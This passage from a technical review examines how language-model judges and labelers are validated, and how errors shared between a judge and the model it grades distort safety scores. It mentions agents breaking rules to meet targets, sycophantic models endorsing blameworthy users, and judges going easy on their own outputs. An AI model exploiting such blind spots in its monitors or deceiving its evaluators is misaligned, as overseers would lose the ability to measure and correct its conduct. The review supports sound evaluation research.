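Both of these tests let a model pass if it agrees with people better than they agree with each other. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, instead require the model to be indistinguishable from a person. They replace each person in turn with the model, calculate alpha for each mixed group, and test whether the average falls within a set margin above or below the human group's alpha. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

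GPT-4o Mini passed on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with or without it (p = 0.004). It failed on judging whether political statements were true (p = 0.155), although alpha changed only from 0.098 to 0.100. It failed because the data were too variable to establish that the model was similar enough to people, not because they showed that it differed.

The political statements also show that one bad labeler can be hard to detect in a large group. Replacing one of the 43 people's labels with random ones lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090. For this reason, Omar and colleagues reduce their margin proportionally for panels larger than three.

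An equivalence test makes sense when researchers want to preserve the variety of human answers, since a model that always gives the most common answer would remove it. The test makes less sense for a team that wants accurate labels, because a model can fail it by being more accurate than the human annotators.

The choice of test can change the verdict on the same data. On DICES-350, the AltRA-Test accepted four of the 11 models, the alternative annotator test accepted nine, and the equivalence test accepted two. Across nine datasets, the first two tests accepted 44 and 42 models respectively and gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases, which works out to a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. A report that a model "passed" therefore needs to name the test and its margin.

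### One seat on the panel

In all three tests, the model replaces one person while the others stay. A pass is therefore evidence that the model can fill one seat on a panel like the one tested. It is not evidence that the model can replace the panel, as the running example shows:

| Panel | Alpha | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0.25 | 84.4% |
| Two people and the model | 0.28 | 86.3% |
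| One person and two copies of the model | 0.53 | 80.0% |
| Three copies of the model | 1.00 | 80.0% |

The first replacement improves both agreement and accuracy. The second raises agreement further, but the two copies of the model always outvote the remaining person, so accuracy falls to the model's own 80%. A team that kept replacing people as long as alpha rose would end up with perfect agreement but a less accurate panel than it started with.

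A pass also can't rule out errors that the model shares with people. Suppose everyone on a panel is fooled by the same 10% of transcripts, half of them violations that look harmless and half harmless replies that look like violations. Each person also makes independent errors on 5% of transcripts. Their alpha is 0.81, which most researchers would consider high, but each person labels only 86% of transcripts correctly.

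A model that misjudges the same transcripts as the human annotators, and makes other errors as often as they do, leaves alpha at 0.81 and passes the AltRA-Test, given enough items. A model that is right on every transcript disagrees with the annotators where they share a mistake, which lowers alpha to 0.75. This drop exceeds the test's margin of 0.019, so the model fails.

This is an extreme case, but Omar and colleagues found a milder version in their simulations. When people tended towards the same wrong label and the models did not, models that were more accurate than the people passed 91% of the time. When the models shared that tendency, they passed every time.

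## Can labelers be graded when no correct answers are available?

The pattern of agreement among several labelers can show how accurate each of them is, provided that they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for this in 1979. Skorski and Landowska fitted a version of it, a latent class model, so their ranking of models against annotators depends on how well the method works.

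Suppose labelers A, B and C label the same transcripts, half of which are violations. A is right on 90% of items, B on 80% and C on 70%. Each is equally accurate on violations and acceptable items, and they err independently. A researcher who sees only their labels knows none of this, but can see that A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%.

Those three figures are enough to recover the accuracies. Define a labeler's *edge* as 2p − 1, where p is the labeler's accuracy, so that a coin toss has an edge of 0 and a perfect labeler has an edge of 1. If two labelers err independently, the product of their edges equals 2g − 1, where g is how often they agree. The products here are 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third cancels out B and C:

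(A's edge)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

A's edge is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

### The Dawid–Skene model, step by step

The Dawid–Skene model extends this idea to any number of labelers, gives each one a separate sensitivity and specificity, and allows for items that some labelers skipped. Researchers usually fit it by starting from a guess and improving it in rounds.

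The majority vote is a common first guess at the correct answers. In the example, A matches it on 89% of items, B on 85% and C on 77%. The figures for B and C are too high, partly because each labeler's own vote helps decide the majority.

The model then uses these scores to re-estimate the correct label for every item. Suppose A calls a transcript acceptable while B and C call it a violation. The probability that A is right and the other two are wrong is 0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 3.1%, and the probability that A is wrong and the other two are right is 0.11 × 0.85 × 0.77 = 7.2%. The chance that A is right is therefore 3.1 / (3.1 + 7.2), or 30%. If violations were rarer, the model would also weight the first figure by how common acceptable transcripts are and the second by how common violations are.

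Next, the model scores the labelers again, using these probabilities in place of the majority's verdicts. On this transcript, A gets credit for 0.30 of a correct answer, and B and C get 0.70 each. The estimated accuracies after this round are 87.8%, 82.4% and 72.4%. With enough items, repeating the two steps brings the estimates to 90%, 80% and 70%, where they stop changing. The fitted model also estimates the violation rate and each item's probability of being a violation.

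The labels alone leave one ambiguity, because every fit has an alternative that matches them equally well but swaps the two classes and rates good labelers as bad and bad ones as good. Researchers choose between the two by assuming that labelers are right more often than wrong.

### Counting the unknowns

Three labelers who each give one of two labels can produce eight patterns. The frequencies of the patterns add up to 100%, so seven of them determine the eighth. The model also has seven unknowns (the violation rate, three sensitivities and three specificities), so the seven frequencies are just enough to solve for them.

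Two labelers produce only four patterns, which gives three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so many different solutions fit. In 1980, Hui and Walter proposed using two populations with different violation rates. Each population gives three frequencies, so there are six frequencies for six unknowns, which are the two violation rates and the labelers' four error rates. If the violation rates were the same, the second population would produce the same frequencies as the first.

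A safety team could try this with logs from two kinds of task, one much riskier than the other. But the method also requires each test to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, according to *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep and goats. Model judges can easily fail this condition. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the judge's specificity fell on responses from an agent with memory.

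Both methods also assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is known, one labeler's mistakes don't help predict another's. With three labelers, estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven frequencies, leaving none to test this assumption. Four labelers give 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so the assumption can be partly tested.

### Two models that make the same mistakes

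Suppose two of the three labelers are models that agree with each other on every item and are right on 80% of them. The third is a person who is right on 90% and errs independently of the models. Each model then agrees with the person on 74% of items (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

The earlier calculation gives each model an edge of 1, or an estimated accuracy of 100%, and the person an edge of 0.48, or 74%. In this solution, the models' shared answer is always correct and every disagreement is the person's mistake. Under independence, only this solution and its mirror image, in which the models are always wrong, reproduce the labels exactly, because two labelers who sometimes erred independently would sometimes disagree.

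The models don't have to be identical to cause trouble. The next table keeps the true accuracies at 80% and 90%, with half the items being violations, and varies the correlation between the two models' errors:

| Correlation between the models' errors | Estimated accuracy of each model | Estimated accuracy of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.2 | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 91.2% | 79.1% |
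| 1 | 100% | 74.0% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the models already rank above the person. In every row, the fitted statistical model reproduces the frequencies of all eight patterns perfectly, so a researcher who checks the fit will find nothing wrong. A good person and two weaker models that share errors would produce the same labels as a mediocre person and two accurate, independent models.

The estimated violation rate can also be wrong. If only 10% of items are violations, the identical models flag 26% of items (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%), and the fitted estimate of the true rate is 26%.

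In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) derived the exact estimates for three medical tests, found that these estimates "have no basis" when independence fails, and cautioned against using the approach in practice. In the 2007 published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, they conclude that researchers must justify their assumptions about dependence, partly by defining the disease clearly and knowing how the tests work.

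That advice is hard to follow for moral labels. The method finds the hidden division of the items that best explains the judges' agreement, which may not be the division between violations and acceptable conduct. If several judges react to alarming words, the method could instead separate items that contain such words from items that don't.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, supports earlier findings that a latent class model that wrongly assumes independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. But this needn't hold when the models being graded copy each other. If the researcher in the example treated the person's labels as the truth, the models would score 74% instead of their true 80%, and the person would score 100% instead of 90%. Both errors are smaller than those of the latent class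 fit, which puts the models 20 points too high and the person 16 points too low.

### A model that helps write its own answer key

Skorski and Landowska ran a separate fit for each language model, so models with shared errors never appeared in the same fit. But each fit included the model as an extra annotator, so the model's labels helped determine the truth used to grade it.

How much this matters depends on how many human labels each text has:

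| Collection | Human labels per text | The model's share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 3.8 | 21% |
| Reddit | 3.4 | 23% |
| News | 1.3 | 43% |

The news collection has 73,001 human annotations for 54,867 passages. If every passage has at least one annotation, then at least two thirds have exactly one. For those passages, the fit has to estimate the correct label from one person's label and the model's. The average crowd worker labeled about 112 passages, while the model labeled nearly the whole collection.

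Passages with only one human label can reveal little about how accurate the labelers are, because there are more unknowns than measurements. Suppose each worker labels a random selection of these passages. Each worker adds two measurements, how often they flag passages that the model flags and how often they flag passages that it doesn't. But each worker also adds two unknowns, their sensitivity and specificity. Three other unknowns remain, the model's two error rates and the true share of passages with moral content, and the only other measurement is the share that the model flags. The researchers would therefore be two measurements short even with thousands of workers, and the labels would always be consistent with the model never being wrong.

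The missing information has to come from the passages with more than one human label and from the researchers' prior assumption that annotators are usually right. Together, these did restrain the fit. On the news passages, the three main models' balanced accuracy ranged from 72% to 89% across the five moral foundations, well short of 100%. GPT-5 mini, reported only for this collection, placed between the 45th and 81st percentiles, so the method doesn't push every added model to the top.

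The published figures therefore can't show how much of the models' lead on news comes from the method. A cleaner comparison would score the model against a truth estimated from people's labels alone. That might work for Twitter and Reddit, where most of the labels are human, but the news passages have too few human labels. Even with this comparison, mistakes that the model shares with people would count in its favour.

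### Modelling the shared errors

Two medical tests often respond to the same thing in the body, so researchers have tried since the 1980s to correct latent class models for dependence between tests. Vacek extended Hui and Walter's model in this way. Such corrections add a term for how much more often two tests err together than they would by chance. The sheep-and-goats study added such terms for two antibody tests because both measured the same biological process.

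Each extra term is another unknown. Four labelers form six pairs, and each pair could need one term for violations and another for acceptable items. With these 12 terms and the nine original unknowns, there would be 21 unknowns but only 15 frequencies to estimate them from. Researchers must therefore decide in advance which labelers share errors, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains. In the example with identical models, even knowing that they are copies would not be enough, because only two distinct labelers would remain.

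A *latent trait* model uses fewer terms. It gives every item a hidden score, γ, drawn from a normal distribution, and sets the probability that a labeler flags the item at

Φ(a + bγ),

where Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each labeler has its own a and b for violations and another pair for acceptable items. The score might represent how misleading a transcript is. Labelers with large values of b react strongly to it, so they tend to go wrong on the same transcripts.

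Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, tested this model on simulated data. It performed acceptably when the data followed its own assumptions, but when the correlations varied widely between pairs of tests, it sometimes did worse than a model that assumes independence. A more flexible model, which estimates a separate correlation for each pair, did better overall. Cerullo and colleagues also found that an earlier simulation study had implemented the latent trait model incorrectly. Its code let γ vary between tests on the same patient, which removed the dependence the model was meant to capture.

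For model judges, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrowed a model from the physics of magnets. If v is 1 when a judge flags an item and 0 otherwise, the probability of a pattern of votes, given the true label, is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ wⱼₖvⱼvₖ).

Each h describes how readily one judge flags items. Each w describes a pair of judges and is positive if they tend to flag the same items. In the most flexible version, h and w can both have different values for violations and acceptable items.

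This lets the model discount agreement between judges that repeat each other. It can also use agreement as evidence. Suppose every judge flags half the violations and half the acceptable items, so no single verdict is informative. If nearly all the judges vote the same way on each violation but split on acceptable items, a large panel can still identify violations by how strongly its members agree. A method that assumes the judges vote independently could not use the same votes to tell violations from acceptable items.

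Balasubramanian and colleagues tried this with six judges on three tasks, fitting their models without correct answers. Their most flexible version correctly labeled 79% of online comments as toxic or not, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. It also did better at judging whether a passage answered a question (90% versus 82%) and whether a summary was accurate (68% versus 61%).

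These results show that the model's combined labels were more accurate, but they don't test how well it estimates each judge's error rates. The model also needs many judges. With six, its most flexible version has 43 unknowns and 63 frequencies to estimate them from, but with three it has 13 unknowns and only seven frequencies. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove results about the best possible use of the votes once the model's parameters are known, but they don't prove that their fitting procedure reliably finds those parameters.

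### Asking one judge many times

A team with only one judge might ask it for ten verdicts on each item and treat them as ten labelers. If the judge tends to repeat its mistakes, this has the same problem as the identical models. A judge that is right on 80% of items and gives the same verdict each time it labels an item would appear to be right on 100%.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how far this happens. They asked seven open models whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, and collected ten verdicts per item. With three prompts and two sets of questions, this gave 42 combinations. The statistical model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate (the false-alarm rate plus the miss rate) in all 42, typically by about 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals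 for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels.

Their alternative, a *beta-binomial* model, gives each item its own probability of a positive verdict, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean depends on the true label. A misleading item might have a 95% probability of a positive verdict even though the correct verdict is negative, so the model no longer counts ten positive verdicts as ten separate pieces of evidence. One additional parameter, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item given its true label, controls how much these probabilities vary between items.

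Estimating that correlation requires more verdicts. Three per item are enough if we assume independence, but the beta-binomial model generally requires five. With four, two different sets of error rates can sometimes explain the verdicts equally well. If the judge always repeats its verdict on an item, no number of repetitions is enough.

The beta-binomial model was more accurate, but it did not solve the problem. On the set of questions with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the human-based figure about 90% of the time, but they had to be 53 percentage points wide on average to do so. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25%, a correlation of 0.75 and ten verdicts per item, its average estimate was 15%, which was better than the 8% estimated under independence but still far too low. Zhang and Martinez measured correlations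 from 0.50 to 0.93 on the same question set, so the simulated correlation is realistic.

In seven of the 42 combinations, all using the harder questions without the reference answer, the judge accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. This violated the usual assumption that a judge is better than chance, so the fit produced the mirror image of the correct solution. No one could have detected this error from repeated verdicts alone.

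### A range instead of a single rate

Since independence is so doubtful, a researcher could drop the assumption. But Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that the violation rate could then be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models label the items and however often they agree.

Suppose the models' flags are unrelated to the truth, so that every pattern of flags is equally common among violations and acceptable items. Any violation rate then fits the data perfectly. Assuming that models flag violations at least as often as they flag acceptable items doesn't help, because the two flagging rates could still be equal.

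What narrows the range is outside evidence about the error rates, such as a minimum sensitivity and specificity measured on items with known labels. Let w be the share of items flagged, a the minimum sensitivity and b the minimum specificity. The true violation rate θ must then satisfy

(w + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ w / a,

with the lower limit set to 0 if the formula makes it negative and the upper limit set to 1 if it exceeds 1.

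Suppose a judge flags 20% of transcripts and has a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a specificity of at least 0.9. The true violation rate is at most 0.20 / 0.8 = 25%, which occurs if every flag is correct and the judge misses as many violations as its minimum sensitivity allows. The rate is at least (0.20 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.9 = 11%, which occurs if the judge catches every violation and raises as many false alarms as its minimum specificity allows. If the sensitivity and specificity were exactly 0.8 and 0.9, the rate would be 14%.

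The rate of rare violations is harder to estimate. In the study of coding agents by Do and colleagues, the judge flagged 9.83% of Claude Code's runs on code-writing tasks. If that judge had the same minimum sensitivity and specificity, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 12%, because a specificity of 90% allows enough false alarms to explain every flag. Ruling out a rate of zero would require a specificity above 90.2%.

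Chen and colleagues tried their bounds on 1,000 responses that three older models had labeled as toxic or not. Experts had found 65% of the responses toxic. The bounds, calculated from each model's measured error rates, placed the rate between 49.7% and 70.7%. Adding the other two models to GPT-4, the most accurate of the three, did not narrow this range. Allowing for uncertainty in those error rates widened it to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

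They also recommend storing which model gave each verdict, not just the number of votes. With only the vote counts and the models' average error rates, the range widened to between 34.8% and 73.1%. Unanimous votes weren't reliable either, since all three models agreed in flagging 4.3% of the non-toxic responses and in missing 14.2% of the toxic ones.

### Certifying that a model beats the average person

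A team may not need to know a model's exact accuracy if it can show that the model is more accurate than people. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a way to show this from human labels alone. They calculate an upper bound on the average person's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the human upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator, provided that two assumptions hold.

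The ceiling comes from how often people agree. Two people who are both right must agree, so their agreement rate can't be lower than the share of items on which both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one person is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. The share on which both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. If everyone has accuracy p and pairs agree at rate g, it follows that p² ≤ g, so

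p ≤ √g.

This formula is an approximation when people differ in accuracy. A version that also counts each person's perfect agreement with themselves is always valid under the assumption, but gives a higher ceiling.

The floor on the model's true accuracy is its agreement with a combined human label, such as a majority vote. Some of that agreement may come from cases where both are wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that when the vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. With two labels, this means the model corrects the vote's mistakes at least as often as it repeats them, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the vote.

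A model can be better than the average person and still fail this test. In the running example with three people who are each right on 75% of items, pairs agree on 62.5%, so the ceiling is √0.625 = 79.1%. The model is right on 80% of items but fails because it agrees with the three-person vote on only 71%. Even a perfect model would fail under the stricter ceiling of 86.6%, because it would agree with the vote on only 84.4%. Larger panels help by making the vote more accurate and bringing the two ceilings closer together.

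Xu and colleagues nevertheless certified some models on existing datasets. In one task, the labeler decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The upper bound on people's accuracy was 87.9%, and the lower bound on the best model's was 91.9%. With 10,000 test items, they were 99.99% confident that the model was better. In a task on whether a text was positive or negative, the corresponding figures were 93.9% and 97.1%, but with only 1,821 items their confidence was 62%. No model passed when the same task had five grades of sentiment.

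They checked their assumptions on images with known correct answers, having ten people label 100 by the most common shape and another 100 by the most common colour. Both assumptions held. On shapes, people were right 54% of the time on average, but 59% of the time when another person was right. When the human vote was wrong about a shape, the weaker of two models gave the correct answer 58% of the time.

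A model that has learned to judge conduct as most people do could break the second assumption. Suppose everyone correctly labels the same 80% of transcripts, and the other 20% contain subtle violations that only 40% of people recognise. The average person is right on 88% of transcripts (80% + 0.4 × 20%). A model that always gives the most common answer is right on only 80%, because it misses every subtle violation.

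A large panel's vote misses them too, so the model agrees with the vote on almost every transcript, and its floor is close to 100%. People agree with each other on 90.4% of transcripts, which gives them a ceiling of 95.1%. The model would therefore pass the test as better than the average person, although it is eight percentage points worse. Only the second assumption fails here.

Xu and colleagues advise collecting some correct answers where possible to check the assumptions. In this example, this check would work only if the sample included subtle violations and someone had established their true labels without relying on a vote.

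## How do errors shared by the judge and the judged model bias safety scores?

A model that can't recognise a subtle violation may also commit it. If the judge can't recognise the violation either, it labels the act acceptable, and the safety score doesn't count it as a violation. A judge can therefore have high sensitivity overall and still miss many of the violations that a particular model commits.

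### How a ranking reverses

Suppose a team tests Model A in 1,000 situations, each with a wrong act that could pass for acceptable. Model A mistakes the wrong act for acceptable and commits it in 200 of them, so its true violation rate is 20%. The judge would make the same mistake in 150 of the situations, so its sensitivity across all 1,000 is 85%.

If the two sets of mistakes were independent, the judge would miss 15% of Model A's violations and report a rate of 17%. If they tend to fall on the same situations, it misses more. Let m be the rate at which the judged model mistakes a wrong act for an acceptable one, j the judge's rate for the same mistake, and r the correlation between them. By the definition of correlation, both are mistaken in this share of situations:

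mj + r√(m(1 − m)j(1 − j)).

Dividing by m gives the share of the model's violations that the judge misses:

j + r√(j(1 − j)(1 − m)/m).

With j = 0.15, m = 0.20 and r = 0.4, this is 0.15 + 0.4 × √0.51, or 44%. The judge misses 87 of the 200 violations and reports a rate of 11.3%.

Suppose Model B has a true violation rate of 15% and shares no errors with the judge. The judge catches 85% of Model B's violations, so the measured rate is 12.8%. Model A then scores as safer even though its true violation rate is higher.

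The example leaves out false flags for simplicity. If the judge also flagged 5% of each model's acceptable acts, it would report 15.3% for Model A and 17.0% for Model B, so the order would still be wrong.

| Correlation between mistakes | Share of Model A's violations missed | Reported rate for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 17.0% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 14.1% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 12.7% |
| 0.4 | 44% | 11.3% |
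| 0.6 | 58% | 8.4% |

The ranking reverses once the correlation passes about 0.30. The correlation can't exceed 0.84 in this example, because the judge makes only 150 mistakes and so can miss at most 150 of the 200 violations.

For a given correlation, the judge misses a larger share of violations when they are rare. Suppose the developer retrains Model A and its true rate falls to 5%, while r stays at 0.4. The judge now misses 77% of the remaining violations, and the reported rate is 1.1%. The reported rate has fallen by a factor of ten, although the true rate has fallen only by a factor of four. If the developer used the same judge during retraining, the correlation would probably rise, because most of the remaining violations would be ones the judge misses.

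Common checks on a judge can miss errors it shares with the judged model. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, ran 1,000 simulations that flipped the judge's labels at random, at rates based on observed disagreement. The model rankings barely changed, but the paper cautions that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. Random flips affect all models in much the same way, so they don't simulate shared errors, which favour the models that resemble the judge.

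Dividing each score by the judge's overall sensitivity gives 13.3% for Model A and 15.0% for Model B, so the order is still wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that error rates estimated once and shared across models can bias the scores, so correcting the order would take human labels for each judged model.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

The best evidence that models share errors comes from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

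Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, but a judge that makes the same error as the model it is judging still gives the wrong score.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. It overrated models from its own provider or family the most.

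Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right, but on the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it gives the same wrong answer ten times and the right answer three times. It gains ten points for the shared errors and loses three for right answers that the judge marks wrong, so its score is 67. A stronger model gets 90 right. On the judge's 20 errors, it gives the same wrong answer five times and the right answer 12 times, so its score is 83. The judge's scores therefore show a gap of 16 points between the models, when the true gap is 30.

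The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to safety labels, because when the only options are "violation" and "no violation", two wrong labels on the same item are always identical. The important measure is then how often the mistakes fall on the same items.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap that adjusts for accuracy. For yes-or-no labels, its simplest form is Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each model is right or wrong, instead of on the labels. Model A and its judge are both right or both wrong in 82.4% of situations, compared with 71% expected by chance, so the measure is (0.824 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.39, close to the correlation of 0.4.

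The study applied the full measure to nine judges and 39 judged models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each judged model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers showed the model's true accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to the judge's. The judge marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing an answer key.

Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Better models also tend to resemble a good judge more, but even after controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case the ranking reversed, as it does for Models A and B. Llama-3.1-70B had a multiple-choice accuracy of 51% and Qwen2.5-7B had 41%, but the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's free-text answers as correct and 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

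These results don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Goel and colleagues point out that testing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The models are also old, and the questions had factual answers. But they also found, across 130 models, that errors became more similar as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. So a team can't assume a more capable judge will be more independent.

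Different types of judges may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models made correlated errors when scoring against rubrics, even with each vendor's higher-tier models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that adding judges to a panel doesn't remove an error they all share.

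### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also favour a similar model for reasons other than shared mistakes, such as the familiarity of its writing. This bias is called *self-preference* when the judge scores its own output and *family preference* when it scores a related model's.

A judge's preference for its own model family is easy to mismeasure because some families are better than others. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of open models by having them choose between answers from every pair of families. No judge scored its own answers. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen answers 62% of the time, 16 points above its average preference for the other families. The Yi judge preferred Yi answers 50% of the time, no more than average.

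Qwen and Yi judges each preferred their own family's answers about eight points more often than other families' judges did. The previous comparison makes Qwen look biased and Yi look fair because it doesn't account for how often the other families' judges preferred those answers, which was 54% of the time for Qwen and 42% for Yi. All four families showed some preference for their own answers, from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

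Controlling for human judgments of quality hardly changed the result. Familiarity may explain much of the result, since judges assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability of a token of another family's. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for familiarity, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61%, though they caution that this doesn't establish that familiarity causes the effect.

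A judge that scores every model's replies leniently can also appear to favour its own. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), Keeman and Keeman had three models reply to simulated users in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Each model then scored all 3,000 replies for psychological safety from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its own replies an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. The researchers call this gap of about one point a self-preference premium.

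But the published averages imply that Gemini also scored the other models' replies about 0.6 points higher than the other two judges did, which leaves only about 0.4 points specific to its own replies. Even that difference could come from the scale's upper limit, because the other models' replies already scored about 4.2 and had less room to gain.

By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was easier on itself than on the other models. It scored its own replies 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, which Keeman and Keeman read as mild self-criticism, but it scored the other models' replies about 0.9 points lower. Again, the scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference.

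Shared errors seem to have a modest effect on safety scores for agents' conduct. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated workplaces where breaking a rule would help them meet a performance target. Four of the models also served as judges. Three of these, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, found violations in their own runs 2.5 to 5 percentage points less often than the median of the other three judges. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.7, had no violations by its own count or by the other judges' median.

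When judging other models' runs, GPT-5.5 and Grok were about four points stricter than the other judges, so they were more lenient towards themselves than the raw figures show. Even so, counting the judges' verdicts on their own runs would have changed only six of 318 final verdicts, all from "violation" to "no violation", and none of the rankings. But taking the median of four judges limits how much any one of them can change a verdict, and a team with a single judge would not have that protection.

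Other recent results are mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on tasks involving images, and *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found it in five of six judges. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters on the same answers and found no significant preference for any of three model families. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage between a GPT judge and a Gemini judge. A team therefore needs to measure self-preference in its own judge on its own task.

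### Moral leanings that many models share

None of these studies shows that models share mistakes about right and wrong. To show this, a study would have to find that many models lean the same way on ethical questions and that this lean is wrong by the chosen standard.

The judge and the judged model may share a tendency to excuse the user. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) gave AI models 2,000 posts in which the vote had gone against the writer, and found that the models endorsed the writers' actions too often. *ELEPHANT* (2025) also found that models often cleared writers whom voters had blamed. Gemini was an exception, as it blamed many writers whom voters had cleared.

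Suppose a safety test checks whether a chatbot wrongly reassures a user who has mistreated a friend. A judge that excuses the same user will not mark the reassurance as a failure. However, the judge reads the conversation as an outsider and has no user to please, so it may be less lenient than the chatbot. Neither study tests models as outside judges of a conversation. The reference answers come from votes by forum members, so an "error" is a disagreement with the majority and may not be a moral mistake.

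Another error the judge and the judged model may share is *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would be no worse. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. According to PsyPost, the models also showed this bias in more realistic dilemmas, where people did not.

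*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for a bias toward inaction with 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. Someone who thinks the deer should die would ask in the first version and stay silent in the second. A model that stays silent in both is choosing inaction regardless of what happens to the deer.

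Eight models did this in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, and five others in 6% to 25%. In all three families compared by size, the larger model did it less often. For example, the rate was 49% for the small Llama model and 11% for the large one.

A judge with omission bias might excuse an agent that notices a dangerous fault and fails to report it. But for the bias to distort scores as in the example of Models A and B, the judge and the agent must show it in the same cases. There is some evidence that they do. Lee and colleagues selected the 218 dilemmas because simulated philosophers disagreed about them, and all 13 models showed more omission bias on these than on the rest. The first eight models averaged about 30% on these dilemmas and 12% on the others. That difference alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.05 between two typical models, far below the 0.30 needed to reverse the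 ranking. The true correlation could be higher, since the dilemmas within each group also differ, but it can't be calculated from the published averages.

The wording of a question can also make a model appear to have a moral leaning. Cheung and colleagues found that most models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. A judge with this tendency would miss violations when asked "Is this a violation?" and raise false alarms when asked "Is this acceptable?" In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments are unreliable.

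Models may also make the same mistakes about other people's values. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. If the standard is local opinion, a judge and a judged model with this bias could misjudge the same conduct in the same direction.

### When the model knows better

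The violations discussed so far have all been mistakes. A model may also do something that it can recognise as wrong, and a similar judge may then be able to flag it.

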